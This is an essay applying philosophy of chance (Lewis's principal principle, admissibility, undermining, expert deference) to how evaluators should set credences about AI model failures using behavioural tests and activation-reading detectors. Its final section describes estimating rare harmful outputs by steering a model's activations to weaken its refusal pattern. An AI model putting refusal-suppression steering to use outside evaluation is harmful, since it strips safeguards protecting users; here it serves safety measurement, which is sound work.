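A colleague of hers is certain that the chance of failure is exactly 0.5%. Before the finding, the two have almost the same credence that the next run will fail. Afterwards, hers is 3.5% and the colleague's is still 0.5%. Lewis calls the colleague's kind of uncertainty "resilient", because it comes from certainty about a chance and admissible evidence can't shift it. So a credence alone does not show whether interpretability evidence is worth collecting. An evaluator who says she knows the chance could ask herself whether any discovery about the weights would make her more worried about the next run. If so, she isn't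 certain of the chance.

A reading taken during a run can matter in both ways at once. In the example of the prompt with two possible first words, the evaluator might be only 95% sure that the chance of "Sure" is 0.01, and give the other 5% to its being 0.5. In either case a tenth of the responses that begin with "Sure" fail, so the query-level chance of failure is either 0.001 or 0.05, and her expected chance is about 0.0035. A reading then shows that the current response has begun with "Sure".

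Her credence that this run will fail should rise to 0.1. "Sure" was also much more likely if the developer's figure was wrong, so her credence in the higher query-level chance rises from 5% to 72%, and her credence that the *next* run of the prompt will fail rises from 0.0035 to about 0.037. The example illustrates Thau's point that admissibility is relative to an outcome. The reading is inadmissible for the current run because it reveals part of what has happened in that run, but it is admissible for the next run, where it is only evidence about the chance.

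Such doubts also matter less when she could easily settle them by testing. If the possible chances of failure are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, 22 clean runs would cancel out a finding that favours the higher chance by 10 to 1, since a model that fails one time in ten would rarely pass that many. If the possible chances are 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, cancelling out the same finding would take about 23,000 clean runs.

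## If the failure rate is known, can a reading from inside the model override it?

Suppose the evaluator knows that a model's deployment-level failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. She also has a detector, a classifier that reads the model's activations during a run. It signals on 90% of the runs that fail and 1% of the runs that don't. Real detectors have much less certain error rates, but assume for now that she knows these figures too. If the detector signals during a run, how strongly should she believe that the run will fail?

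In a million runs, the evaluator should expect 1,000 failures, and the detector will signal on 900 of them. It will also signal on 1% of the other 999,000 runs, which is 9,990 false alarms. So 900 of the 10,890 runs with a signal will fail, and if the detector signals, her credence in failure should be 900/10,890, or about 8.3%. Of the 989,110 runs without a signal, 100 will fail, so if the detector doesn't signal, her credence should be about 1 in 9,900.

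The signal has made her 83 times as confident of failure, but it gives her no reason to think that the rate of 1 in 1,000 was mistaken. About 1.1% of runs produce a signal, and the two credences average back to the known rate:

(0.01089 × 0.0826) + (0.98911 × 0.000101) ≈ 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001

The known chances make it almost certain that close to 900 failures will occur among the 10,890 signalled runs and close to 100 among the silent ones. If she kept her credence at the known rate of 0.001 out of respect for those chances, she would instead expect about 11 failures among the signalled runs and 989 among the silent ones.

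If the detector signalled on 5% of runs instead of the expected 1.1%, at least one of her figures would have to be wrong. If the detector's error rates were right, the failure rate x would satisfy 0.9x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.05, which makes it about 4.5%.

### Two kinds of expert

A person can defer to the chances and still hold a credence that differs from a known chance, because there are two reasons for deferring to an expert. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes an expert who has more information from one who is better at judging what evidence supports. If you ask a friend by the window whether it is raining, you defer to him because he can see something you can't. If you take your test results to a doctor, you already have the information and want her to interpret it, so you would not settle for the opinion she held before she saw the results.

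Hall thinks chance is like the doctor. A person whose total evidence is E should defer to the chance of A *given* E:

C(A | E, and the chance of A given E is x) = x

This is essentially the formula that Schwarz reached by rewriting the principle without admissibility. Here E includes the signal, and the chance of failure given a signal is 0.083. Keeping your credence at 0.001 would be like following the doctor's earlier opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives similar advice about human advisors. If you defer completely to the way an advisor responds to evidence, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence.

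Sometimes a chance also reflects information the evaluator lacks. The query-level chance does, since it already reflects every fact about the weights. But the deployment-level rate doesn't reflect the detector's reading on a particular run.

An evaluator's total evidence will rarely match the exact facts on which someone has defined a chance. Meacham shows that chances can still determine what her credence should be. Someone who knows everything about the world except how three fair coin tosses will land should give each of the eight possible sequences a credence of 1/8. If she then learns that at least two of the three landed heads, she should drop the sequences this rules out and rescale the rest. Four sequences remain, three of which begin with heads, so her credence that the first toss landed heads should be 3/4, even though none of the coins had a 3/4 chance of landing heads.

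### Why a finer chance trumps a coarser one

Handfield and Wilson state the general condition that keeps such figures consistent. Let E_C be a coarser, or less detailed, evidence base, and let E_F be a finer one that includes it. Here E_C might be the fact that a run is taking place in deployment, and E_F that fact plus the signal. P_C and P_F are the corresponding chances. The condition, which Handfield and Wilson call Alignment, is

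P_C(A | E_F) = P_F(A)

The coarser chance of A, conditional on the finer facts, must equal the finer chance of A. This condition follows from applying the principal principle to both chances. As before, C is a reasonable initial credence function and T is the true theory of how chances depend on the facts.

1. The principle requires that P_C(A) = C(A | E_C and T) and P_F(A) = C(A | E_F and T).
2. E_F consists of E_C and some further fact X, here the signal. So P_F(A) = C(A | E_C and X and T).
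3. Conditioning on E_C and T turns C into P_C, and conditioning on X as well turns the result into P_C(A | X). So P_F(A) = P_C(A | X).
4. P_C already gives E_C a probability of 1, so adding E_C to the condition changes nothing. Therefore P_F(A) = P_C(A | E_C and X) = P_C(A | E_F).

If a developer claimed that signalled runs had a 20% chance of failing, but still maintained the overall failure rate and the detector's error rates, no reasonable initial credences could match all those figures. Handfield and Wilson also prove the converse, that if Alignment holds, anyone who follows the coarser chance and then updates on the finer facts will also follow the finer chance.

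Someone who knows both chances should use the finer one, because the finer facts include the coarser ones. The finer facts may add a lot to what a person knows from the coarser facts, which add nothing once the finer facts have been taken into account.

Handfield and Wilson use poker to illustrate this, and we can calculate the chances for a hand of Texas hold 'em. A player holds two hearts, two of the four shared cards on the table are also hearts, and the dealer is about to turn over the last shared card. Nine of the 46 cards she cannot see are hearts, so her chance of getting another is 9/46, or 19.6%. A television viewer can also see her opponent's two cards. Given what the viewer sees, the chance is 9/44, or 20.5%, if neither of those cards is a heart, and 7/44, or 15.9%, if both are.

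The viewer has no reason to compromise between 15.9% and the player's 19.6%, since he has already used everything she can see. The player hasn't made a mistake either, because averaging the viewer's chance over all the pairs of cards her opponent might hold gives exactly 9/46.

By the same reasoning, an alarming signal can be irrelevant. Suppose the detector reads only the activations on the prompt. It signals, but the evaluator knows from extensive sampling that the query-level chance of failure on this exact prompt is 0.0002. Her credence should be 0.0002, not 0.083, because the query-level chance already reflects that signal. The 0.083 is an average over all the prompts that set off the detector, and this prompt is one of the safer ones.

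If the detector instead reads activations halfway through the response, neither 0.0002 nor 0.083 is based on all her evidence. She needs the chance of failure given both the prompt and the signal, which she may not know.

### When two classifications give different rates

Trumping does not tell us which chance to use if neither body of facts includes the other. Handfield and Wilson's example compares chances based on the levels of all the rivers in Melbourne with chances based on the level of the Yarra along its whole length. Part of the Yarra runs through Melbourne, so the two sets of facts overlap, but each contains something the other lacks. The chances must agree once we condition both on all the river levels. Someone who doesn't know all those levels has two different figures and no rule for choosing between them.

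This is a form of the reference class problem, which arises because any single case belongs to many classes with different rates. Suppose half of the model's inputs are coding requests, and the detector signals on a coding run. Signalled runs fail 8.3% of the time and coding runs fail 0.01% of the time, but these two rates don't determine how often signalled coding runs fail.

These figures do not determine the answer. A million runs contain about 50 coding failures. The detector misses 100 failures overall, which might include all 50, in which case no signalled coding run would fail. It could also catch all 50 and raise false alarms only on other tasks, so that every signalled coding run would fail.

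The evaluator has to know or assume the detector's error rates on code. If they are the same as elsewhere, the detector catches 45 of the 50 coding failures and raises about 5,000 false alarms on coding runs, so her credence should be about 0.9%. But perhaps most of its false alarms come from violent stories, and it raises them on only 0.1% of coding runs. That would be about 500 false alarms, and if it still catches 45 failures, her credence should be 8.3% after all.

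If she thought before the run that these two possibilities were equally likely, her credence in failure should now be 1.6%. A signal on a coding run is about nine times as likely if false alarms are common, so seeing one should raise her credence in the higher false alarm rate to about 90%. The midpoint, 4.6%, is too high because it ignores this evidence.

She can measure the false alarm rate quickly. In 10,000 ordinary coding runs, almost none of which will fail, she should expect about 100 signals if the rate is 1% and about 11 if it is 0.1%. Checking how many coding failures the detector catches would take much longer, because the same 10,000 runs would contain only about one failure.

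Philosophers have also worried that the reference class problem leaves a single case with no definite probability. Handfield and Wilson think their account avoids this worry because it makes every chance relative to an evidence base. On their account, nobody has to decide whether 0.01% or 8.3% is *the* chance that the run will fail. This seems right, but it does not tell the evaluator what to believe when she has facts from both classes. The joint chance exists, since the model's scores and the mix of inputs determine it, but she doesn't know what it is.

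She also shouldn't try to solve the problem by using ever narrower classes. Handfield and Wilson mention chances relative to the names of all dogs with exactly one thousand fleas, and doubt that such chances would be useful even if they existed. An evaluator could invent a similar class, such as prompts with 17 commas. If she searched enough such classes, some would have unusually high failure rates by luck. A rate for a narrow class is useful only if she has enough runs to estimate it, or some reason to expect the class to affect the failure rate.

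### Can she defer to two estimates at once?

When a behavioural estimate and an internal one disagree, treating them as two experts and averaging them is often incoherent, as Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*. Suppose two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, sometimes disagree. You want to adopt Al's forecast of rain as your credence if you know only his, adopt Bert's if you know only Bert's, and take a weighted average, always with the same weights, if you know both. No set of credences that obeys the laws of probability can meet all three conditions.

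Schwarz's *How to serve two epistemic masters* gives an informal explanation. Suppose that two forecasters, Al and Bert, never give a probability below 1%, and that Al has just said 1%. Bert's forecast must be the same or higher. If you plan to move partway towards Bert's forecast whenever it is higher, then your credence before you hear from him should already be above 1%, which contradicts your plan to adopt Al's 1%.

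In Gallow's proof, let a and b be the two forecasts. Your credence after hearing only a must equal the expected value of your credence after hearing both. For this to equal a, the expected value of b given a must be a. Likewise, the expected value of a given b must be b. So a², b² and ab all have the same expected value. The expected value of (a − b)², which is a² − 2ab + b², is therefore zero, so the forecasters can never disagree.

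We can test this on the detector, assuming its error rates are the same for every task. Coding runs are half of all runs and fail 10 times in 100,000, so the other half must fail 190 times in 100,000 to give the overall rate of 1 in 1,000. The behavioural estimate depends only on the task, and the internal estimate only on the detector. The figures below are failures per 100,000 runs.

| Run | Behavioural estimate | Internal estimate | Average of the two | Correct figure |
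|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, signal | 10 | 8,264 | 4,137 | 892 |
| Other task, signal | 190 | 8,264 | 4,227 | 14,627 |
| Coding, silence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Other task, silence | 190 | 10 | 100 | 19 |

Each estimate is accurate by itself, since 8.3% of signalled runs and 0.01% of coding runs fail, but their average is inaccurate. In a million runs, someone who used the average would expect about 456 failures among the signalled runs, when there will be about 900.

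The correct failure rate often lies outside the range of the two estimates. When the detector signals on a task other than coding, the correct rate is higher than both. When it doesn't signal on a coding run, the two estimates are almost equal, but the correct rate is only a tenth of either. Coding runs fail a tenth as often as average, and so do runs without a signal. These are separate reasons for confidence, so a coding run without a signal fails about a hundredth as often as average.

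Gallow considers it implausible that you should reject a probability that two experts agree on. He prefers to say that it can be rational to follow neither expert individually, or to rank them and let one override the other. This may be the best response when forecasters discuss their forecasts with each other, as Al and Bert do. But Schwarz points out that if two investigators have looked at different evidence about a crime, and each is 80% confident that Jones did it, you may well be more than 80% confident. Likewise, the evaluator can follow either of her estimates when it is the only one she has, as long as she doesn't assume that the answer must lie between them when she has both.

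Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result from weighted averages to every rule that always puts your credence strictly between two different forecasts, as long as each expert has finitely many possible forecasts. They also describe a rule that sometimes escapes the problem. A child with a peanut allergy has picked a cookie at random, and the parents want to know whether it had a peanut butter filling. One teacher remembers only the colour, and knows that 60% of black cookies and 40% of white ones were filled. Another remembers only the shape, and knows that 70% of round cookies and 30% of square ones were filled. If a and b are the two teachers' figures, the rule gives

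ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For a black, round cookie this is 0.42/0.54, or about 78%. That would be correct for a bowl of 100 cookies if 21 of the 27 black, round ones were filled. But a bowl with 25 cookies of each type could have only 15 of its black, round ones filled, or all 25, and still fit everything the teachers know. The teachers' figures alone don't show which bowl the child chose from.

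The rule would also mislead the evaluator because it gives the right answer for independent evidence only when the outcome started with a 50% chance, and failures are far rarer than that. For a silent coding run, it would put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000. To correct it, she would multiply the odds of failure from the two estimates and divide by the odds she started with, so that she doesn't count the low initial rate twice.

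How she should combine the estimates therefore depends on how their evidence is related, as Weatherson (2021) argues about experts in general in *Mixing Expert Opinion*. If one estimate used all the evidence behind the other and more, she could ignore the less informed one. The internal estimate does not always have this advantage. The activations depend on the whole prompt, but this detector outputs only a signal or silence, so most of the information in them never reaches her. In the table, the type of task still changes her credence after a signal.

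If an evaluator knows that one estimate is better informed but not which, compromise can be reasonable. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) describes two experts, one of whom has all the other's evidence and more, with a coin toss deciding which. The expert with the more extreme opinion is probably the better informed, so that opinion deserves more weight. The evaluator can then follow either expert alone and still end up between them when they disagree. This is consistent with Gallow's proof because the weights change with the forecasts, and with Wroński and Gyenis's because each expert has infinitely many possible forecasts.

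### Do new tools change the chance?

Would this run's chance of failure have been 0.001 if nobody had built the detector, and did building it raise the chance to 0.083?

Having a detector does not change the chance of failure relative to each evidence base. Given only that a run takes place in deployment, its chance of failing is 0.001. Given the facts about its activations that would produce a signal, its chance is 0.083, even if nobody ever checks them. But as detectors become part of ordinary testing, people may come to mean a different one of these chances by "the chance that this run will fail". On Handfield and Wilson's account, which chance they mean depends on which methods of finding things out they accept.

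Their account is less clear about the period before the invention. They count evidence as "available" if people could obtain it in principle, even if they can't at present. The activations were always in the computer's memory, so evaluators arguably could have read them before anyone knew how to interpret them. On this reading, the chance was 0.083 all along. On a stricter reading, a method has to exist before it can be part of a conversation, and the chance people were talking about was 0.001.

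In some cases in physics, no new instrument would improve on the known probabilities. Bohmian mechanics is a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. Given the usual assumption about the particles' starting positions, nobody can measure their positions with unlimited accuracy, and the theory's probabilities are chances relative to the facts people can measure. Software has no such limit, because a computer can record every activation exactly. Any failure rate that leaves out the activations could therefore be superseded by one that includes them.

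The evaluator does not need to decide which sense of "available" is correct if she states what each figure takes into account. The chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 for a deployment run, and 1 in 12 for a deployment run on which this detector has signalled. If someone later builds a better detector, both figures can remain correct, but she should stop using them for runs where she has the new detector's reading and knows the chance of failure given that reading.

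## Can the principle fail even for evidence that looks admissible?

In the cases so far, a known chance was the wrong credence only when the evaluator had evidence that the chance didn't reflect, such as a signal from a detector. Two arguments suggest that the principle can fail even without such evidence. According to the first, a statement of the chance can by itself reveal something about the future. According to the second, news that seems to favour neither failure nor success can cut the evaluator's credence in failure to a ninth of the known chance.

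### Chances that undermine themselves

Suppose a developer runs a model exactly twice and then deletes it. One run fails and the other does not. If the chance of failure is the proportion of runs that fail, it is 1/2, and if the runs are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/4. But if both had failed, the proportion would have been 1, and so would the chance. Someone who is certain that there are only two runs and that the chance is 1/2 can infer that exactly one fails. Her credence that both fail must then be 0, but the principal principle requires it to be 1/4.

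Lewis called a future like the one with two failures "undermining". It has some chance of happening, but if it happened, the chances would be different from what they actually are. *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* (Vranas 2002) quotes Lewis admitting that this is "certainly very peculiar".

The problem mattered to Lewis because of a view he called Humean supervenience. He compared the world to a picture made of dots, whose symmetry depends entirely on which dots are where. He thought that chances and laws of nature similarly depend on what happens at each point in space and time. His own theory was more complicated than counting failures, because it took chances from the summary of the world's history that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. But that history includes the future, so a strange enough future would have led to a different summary. Hoefer's theory, which defines chances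 by the overall pattern of events, has the same consequence.

The problem doesn't arise for someone who thinks chances are basic features of the world rather than summaries of it. On that view, both runs could fail even though each had a 1/2 chance of failing.

On Lewis's view, statements about chances reveal something about the future. Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, describes the difficulty by saying that the theory of chance turns out to be "a kind of crystal ball". Lewis could have kept his view and ruled such statements inadmissible, but the principle would then never apply, because every use of it starts from a statement about a chance.

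### The New Principle

In 1994, Hall, Thau and Lewis proposed a replacement, the New Principle:

C(A | H and T) = Ch(A | T)

Here H is the history of the world so far, T is a theory of chance, and Ch gives the chances according to T. Supposing T is true, credence in A should equal the chance of A *given T*, which can differ from the unconditional chance of A.

In the example, T puts the chance of failure at 1/2, which is correct only if exactly one run fails. Each of the four possible results has a chance of 1/4, and T is compatible with two of them. Given T, the chance that both runs fail is therefore 0, as it should be. The chance that the first run fails is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so the answer for a single run does not change.

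With more runs, the old and new principles soon become hard to tell apart. Suppose a model will run 1,000 times in all, and its chance of failure is 0.01 because exactly 10 of those runs fail. The old principle gives a credence of 0.01² = 0.0001 that two particular runs both fail. The new one gives

10/1,000 × 9/999 ≈ 0.00009

which is about 10% lower. With 10,000 failures in a million runs, the difference shrinks to about 0.01%. Hall and Lewis both argued that the old principle remains a good approximation in ordinary cases.

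Lewis accepted the change reluctantly. According to *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* (Vranas, 2002), Lewis still thought that the old principle captured what people mean by chance, and he concluded that "nothing perfectly deserves the name". Vranas thinks that Lewis conceded too much. When a detector signals, an evaluator already uses the rule that credence should match the chance given the evidence. The New Principle follows from this rule when the evidence is the history and the theory of chance.

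Vranas also denies that information about the future is always inadmissible. If you know that a coin is fair, learning that 99 of its next 100 tosses will land heads should raise your credence in heads on the next toss to 99%, but learning that 50 will land heads should leave it at 50%. A statement about a chance might likewise reveal something about the future without changing what your credence should be, and Vranas concludes that the old principle holds exactly in ordinary cases. This seems right for single runs, but the pair of runs above also looks ordinary, and there the two principles differ by 10% for anyone who equates chance with proportion and knows the total number of runs.

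In *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, Vranas argues that Lewis never derived a real contradiction. Lewis claimed only that chances depend on the pattern of events in "worlds like ours". In some other possible world, both runs might fail while the chance was still 1/2, so the combination is not strictly impossible and a credence of 1/4 is allowed. The logic is sound, but it has an odd consequence. Someone certain that the chance was 1/2 who accepted Lewis's view of worlds like ours would need a credence of at least 1/4 that the actual world was not one of them. Vranas's reply also fails if chance is a proportion by definition, since a definition holds in every possible world.

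### Averaging over theories

Ismael thinks the mistake was to condition on a theory of chance. People use such theories without ever being certain of one, because all their evidence comes from a finite past. Ismael's "General Recipe" is to use the expected chance of A, averaged over the possible theories, as one's credence in A. Any credence a person gives to a future that would undermine T is credence she takes away from T, so she should never be certain of T while thinking such a future might happen.

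*Undermining Undermined* (Roberts 2001) also defends Humean supervenience without revising the concept of chance. Ismael compares Roberts's rule to the advice to follow the flow of traffic and never speed. The two instructions conflict only if the traffic is speeding. Roberts argues that people whose evidence comes from the past will never face the corresponding conflict about chance.

The General Recipe still goes wrong when someone knows that there will be exactly two runs. Suppose that before either run, she has a credence of 1/4 that neither will fail, 1/2 that exactly one will, and 1/4 that both will. If chance is the proportion of failures, these are also her credences that the chance is 0, 1/2 and 1. The recipe then sets her credence that both runs fail at

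(1/4 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 1) = 3/8

but we have already assumed that this credence is 1/4. The New Principle gives the right answer because it replaces the chance of 1/4 in the middle term with 0. Ismael's defence is that theories of chance do not normally assign a chance to a complete history, because more events could always follow. That is reasonable for the whole universe, but the person in the example knows that no third run will follow.

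### When past runs settle the next one

An evaluator can face a similar problem without holding any theory about the nature of chance. Suppose the evaluator knows that exactly 10 of the 1,000 runs in a developer's stored logs failed, and she reads the logs in random order. After she has read r logs and found k failures, her credence that the next log records a failure should be (10 − k)/(1,000 − r).

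| Logs read | Failures found | Credence that the next log records a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 500 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 10 | 0 |
| 990 | 0 | 100% |

When she has found all ten failures, she can be certain that the next run succeeded. Yet the logs she has read are ordinary records of the past, which Lewis counted as generally admissible. If she didn't know the total, earlier failures would make no difference given a known chance of failure, and would otherwise be a reason to expect more. Here each failure is a reason to expect fewer, because it leaves fewer of the ten for the remaining runs.

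This is not a counterexample to the principle, because the statement that 10 of the 1,000 runs failed is partly about the logs she has not yet read, which makes it inadmissible when she combines it with the logs she has read. The 1% figure is correct for a log drawn from the whole batch, but she would be mistaken to keep using it for a log drawn from the unread ones.

The same effect appears more weakly if a developer's figure is the proportion of failures over a model's whole life. Vranas points out that you can know an overall frequency without knowing the frequency in future trials, because you may not know how many trials are still to come. Suppose that 20 of a model's first 1,000 runs fail, and someone knows that its lifetime failure rate will be exactly 1%. If there are only 1,000 more runs, none of them can fail, but if there are a million more, 9,990 of them (0.999%) must fail.

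The query-level chance cannot undermine itself in this way, because it comes from the model's scores, not from a record of outcomes. If that chance is 1/2, it remains 1/2 even if two runs of the prompt both fail.

Whether the principle can fail for the deployment-level rate depends on what the developer means by that rate. If it is the probability of failure on an input drawn from a stated distribution, no series of results could contradict it. But the developer might mean the proportion of actual deployment runs that will fail, or might define the mix of inputs by what users will actually send. Either figure is partly a fact about the future. For example, if there are only ten inputs and one is a dangerous prompt, then once a user has sent that prompt, the remaining inputs must be safe. This effect would be negligible over a billion inputs, but it could matter in a small pilot or in an audit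 of a fixed set of logs, where an evaluator should ask whether the developer's percentage is a probability or a count.

### Learning that two things match

The other argument uses a biconditional, a statement of the form "A if and only if F", and doesn't rely on how chances depend on outcomes. Suppose the evaluator is certain that a run had a 0.001 chance of failing. She also has a credence of 0.1 that a particular internal feature was active during the run, and she treats the feature's activity and the failure as independent. A colleague who has examined the finished run tells her only that it failed if and only if the feature was active.

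The colleague has not said whether the run failed or whether the feature was active, so the news may seem to give her no reason to change her credence in failure. But in a million such runs, she should expect 1,000 failures, with the feature active in 100 of them, and 999,000 successes, with the feature inactive in 899,100. The colleague's statement rules out all the other runs. Her credence in failure should now be

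100 / (100 + 899,100) ≈ 0.00011

The statement rules out 90% of the possible failures but only 10% of the possible successes. Her credence that the feature was active falls from 0.1 to the same 0.00011, since she now knows that either the model failed and the feature was active, or neither happened.

In general, if the chance of failure is x and her credence in the feature is q, her new credence in failure is

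xq / (xq + (1 − x)(1 − q))

With x = 0.001, this is about 0.009 if q is 0.9 and 0.5 if q is 0.999. It stays at 0.001 only if q is 1/2.

### From biconditionals to indifference

Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, use this fact to argue that Lewis's principle has a surprising consequence. They imagine two tests, each with a positive or negative result. You know only that the first has a 0.8 chance of being positive. If you learn that the second was positive, your credence that the first is positive should stay at 0.8, because nothing you know connects them. Hawthorne and colleagues think it should also stay at 0.8 if you learn only that the two results match. Although this connects the tests, you have no evidence about the second from which to infer anything about the first.

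If they are right, your credence in the second test's being positive can have only one value. Setting the formula above equal to x and dividing both sides by x gives

q = xq + (1 − x)(1 − q)

Subtracting xq from both sides leaves (1 − x)q = (1 − x)(1 − q), so q = 1 − q, and q must be 1/2. Your credence in a positive result must therefore equal your credence in a negative one.

This is a version of the principle of indifference, which tells people without evidence to divide their credence equally among the possibilities. It is much more controversial than Lewis's principle, and many philosophers accept only Lewis's. Hawthorne and colleagues argue that these philosophers should accept both principles or neither. They apply their conclusion only to propositions without logical structure, since some complex propositions contain information about their own probability. For example, nobody should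 have a credence of 1/2 that ticket 97 won a fair lottery with a thousand tickets.

The argument does not apply to someone who has evidence about the second test. Hawthorne and colleagues give a case where such evidence supports a credence of 0.8 in a positive result, and they agree that news of a match is then inadmissible. By the formula, that news should raise credence that the first test is positive from 0.8 to 0.94. So if the evaluator's credence of 0.1 comes from seeing the feature in a tenth of earlier runs, they too would allow her credence in failure to fall to 0.00011. They disagree with their critics only about what she should believe if she knows nothing about the feature.

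### Replies to the argument

The obvious objection is that a match favours one result or the other, depending on a person's initial credences. Hawthorne and colleagues reply that the principle is supposed to constrain those credences. If the credences also determined which evidence was admissible, the principle would require credence to equal the chance only in cases where it already did.

In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew avoids this triviality with a definition of admissibility much like Hall's: the evidence and the outcome must be independent according to every chance function that might be the true one. News of a match does not meet this definition. If the second test is independent of the first and has a 0.5 chance of being positive, the chance that the first is positive, given a match, is still 0.8. If the second test has a 0.2 chance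 of being positive, the first test's chance given a match falls to 0.5. Varying the second test's chance can produce any figure, so someone who does not know that chance has no reason to assume that 0.8 is still correct.

Pettigrew also shows directly that someone can follow a version of Lewis's principle without being indifferent. Before getting any evidence, a person might think the chance that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour could be anything from 0 to 1. She can weight these possibilities as she likes, so her expected chance need not be 1/2. The principle still requires her credence in any outcome, given some evidence, to equal her expected chance of that outcome given the same evidence.

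Pettigrew accepts an awkward result of this definition. Suppose a person knows only that a coin in Quito has a 50% chance of landing heads, and then learns that it will rain in Addis Ababa. If she started out thinking that rain there probably makes heads in Quito more likely, then on Pettigrew's view the news may move her credence above 50%, even though the rain seems irrelevant. Insisting that the possible connections must cancel out would mean assuming the principle of indifference. It is hard to believe that a reasonable person would respond this way, but the result matters little to evaluators, who have plenty of evidence that coins do not respond to distant weather.

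Titelbaum and Hart object to the underlying intuition that learning of a match cannot affect credence in either result. The intuition fails for a fair coin and a fair die. If you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if the die landed on six, six of the twelve equally likely combinations remain, and only one has heads. Your credence in heads should therefore fall from 1/2 to 1/6. Hawthorne and colleagues can reply that you have evidence about the die in this case, but it is unclear why the intuition should become reliable without that evidence.

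Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, show that the same conclusion follows without anything resembling Lewis's principle. In the algebra above, x could be any credence strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not it came from a chance. The argument depends instead on the assumption that learning of a match changes nothing, which it seems best to reject.

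Gallow (2020), in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, shows that Lewis's principle conflicts with a stronger principle of indifference, under which a person divides her credence equally among all the complete possibilities she can describe. Suppose an evaluator describes the world with just two statements, "the run fails" and "the chance of failure is 0.001". Each can be true or false, so she gives each of the four possibilities a credence of 1/4. Her credence in failure, given that the chance is 0.001, is then (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, but Lewis's principle requires 0.001. Adding more statements to the language does not remove the conflict. The version defended by Hawthorne and colleagues is weaker, because it fixes her credence in simple propositions one at a time. Still, Gallow's result shows that she cannot safely treat all ignorance as a reason for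 equal credences.

### Matches in a language model

An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute to interpret a detector. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the detector signals on 90% of failures and 1% of successes. A colleague tells her that the detector was right about a run, but not whether it signalled. In a million runs, the detector is right about 900 failures and 989,010 successes, so her credence in failure should be 900/989,910, or about 0.00091. This is slightly below 0.001 because the detector is right about 99% of successes but only 90% of failures. If it were right about 99% of both, her credence would stay at 0.001. Whether the news that the detector was right is admissible therefore depends on its error rates, which she can measure and has no reason to assume are equal.

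The evaluator should also distinguish a match in one run from a general connection. Suppose researchers discover from the weights that, on a certain prompt, there is no chance that the model fails without the feature becoming active, or that the feature becomes active without the model failing. Pettigrew treats such statements about chances as admissible. If the evaluator is certain that the query-level chance of failure is 0.001, her credence in failure should stay at 0.001, and her credence that the feature will become active should fall from 0.1 to 0.001. The colleague's report about a single run favoured success because, given what she believed, a match was more likely in a successful run. A general connection guarantees a match whether or not the run fails, so it favours neither outcome.

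If her 0.1 was only a guess, she can easily make this correction. But if she had repeatedly measured the feature on that prompt and found it active in a tenth of the runs, the researchers' discovery, her measurements and the failure chance of 0.001 could not all be correct, and she would have to find out which was wrong.

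## How much can present interpretability evidence tell an evaluator?

An evaluator needs real figures to apply these rules, and researchers can now get some of them partly from a model's weights and activations. This evidence may improve her estimate of a chance of failure, help her anticipate failure in a particular run, or reveal a disposition that ordinary tests never trigger. Estimates of the chance are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare them with the results of many more runs.

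How much a finding should change the evaluator's credence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if her suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the suspicion by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### Sampling from a less safe model

If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 runs, more than a third of 1,000-run tests will contain no failures. With importance sampling, an evaluator can estimate the failure rate more precisely from the same number of runs by drawing responses from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

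Take the simplified model that begins 1% of its responses with "Sure" and fails on a tenth of those. Suppose that a less safe version begins with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the original would. In 1,000 runs of this version, the evaluator should expect 500 responses that begin with "Sure" and 50 failures. Each of these failing responses is 50 times as likely under the less safe version as under the original, so she counts it as one-fiftieth of a failure:

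(50 × 1/50) / 1,000 = 0.001

This is the right answer, and the method gets close to it fairly reliably. The standard deviation of her estimate is about 14% of the true value, compared with 100% for an estimate from 1,000 ordinary runs. She would need about 53,000 ordinary runs to get the same precision.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to real models. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version gives it, their estimate from k responses is

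(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful responses

An automated judge decides which responses are harmful. The rest of the procedure has three steps.

1. They make the model less safe by activation steering, which means changing its activations while it runs. For harmful requests, they weaken a pattern of activations associated with refusal.
2. They adjust how far the new version departs from the original. With too little steering, failures stay rare. With too much, the model produces responses that the original would hardly ever give, and the estimates become unstable. To limit this, they can mix the two models' token probabilities, or return to the original model after the first few tokens.
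3. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then use the same settings to estimate the chance of a harmful response to every request.

With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

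These estimates provide information that simpler counts leave out. For example, 74% of requests drew at least one harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B in 10,000 samples, but that percentage is not a chance of failure. A request on which the model fails half the time is almost certain to be among the 74%, but even one on which it fails once in 14,000 runs has about an even chance of being included. The evaluator should treat these two requests very differently, and importance sampling lets her tell them apart.

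The estimate comes from weighing outputs, and nobody has to understand what the steered activation pattern represents. The result should change the evaluator's credence about the query-level chance, but it gives her no reason to worry about one run of a prompt more than another.

The method can underestimate the chance of failure, and its results may not show this. Suppose that half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the less safe version produces only once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost always miss them and give about half the true figure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) raises the related problem that Angell and colleagues cannot set up their method without examples of the failure, and such examples can be very hard to find.

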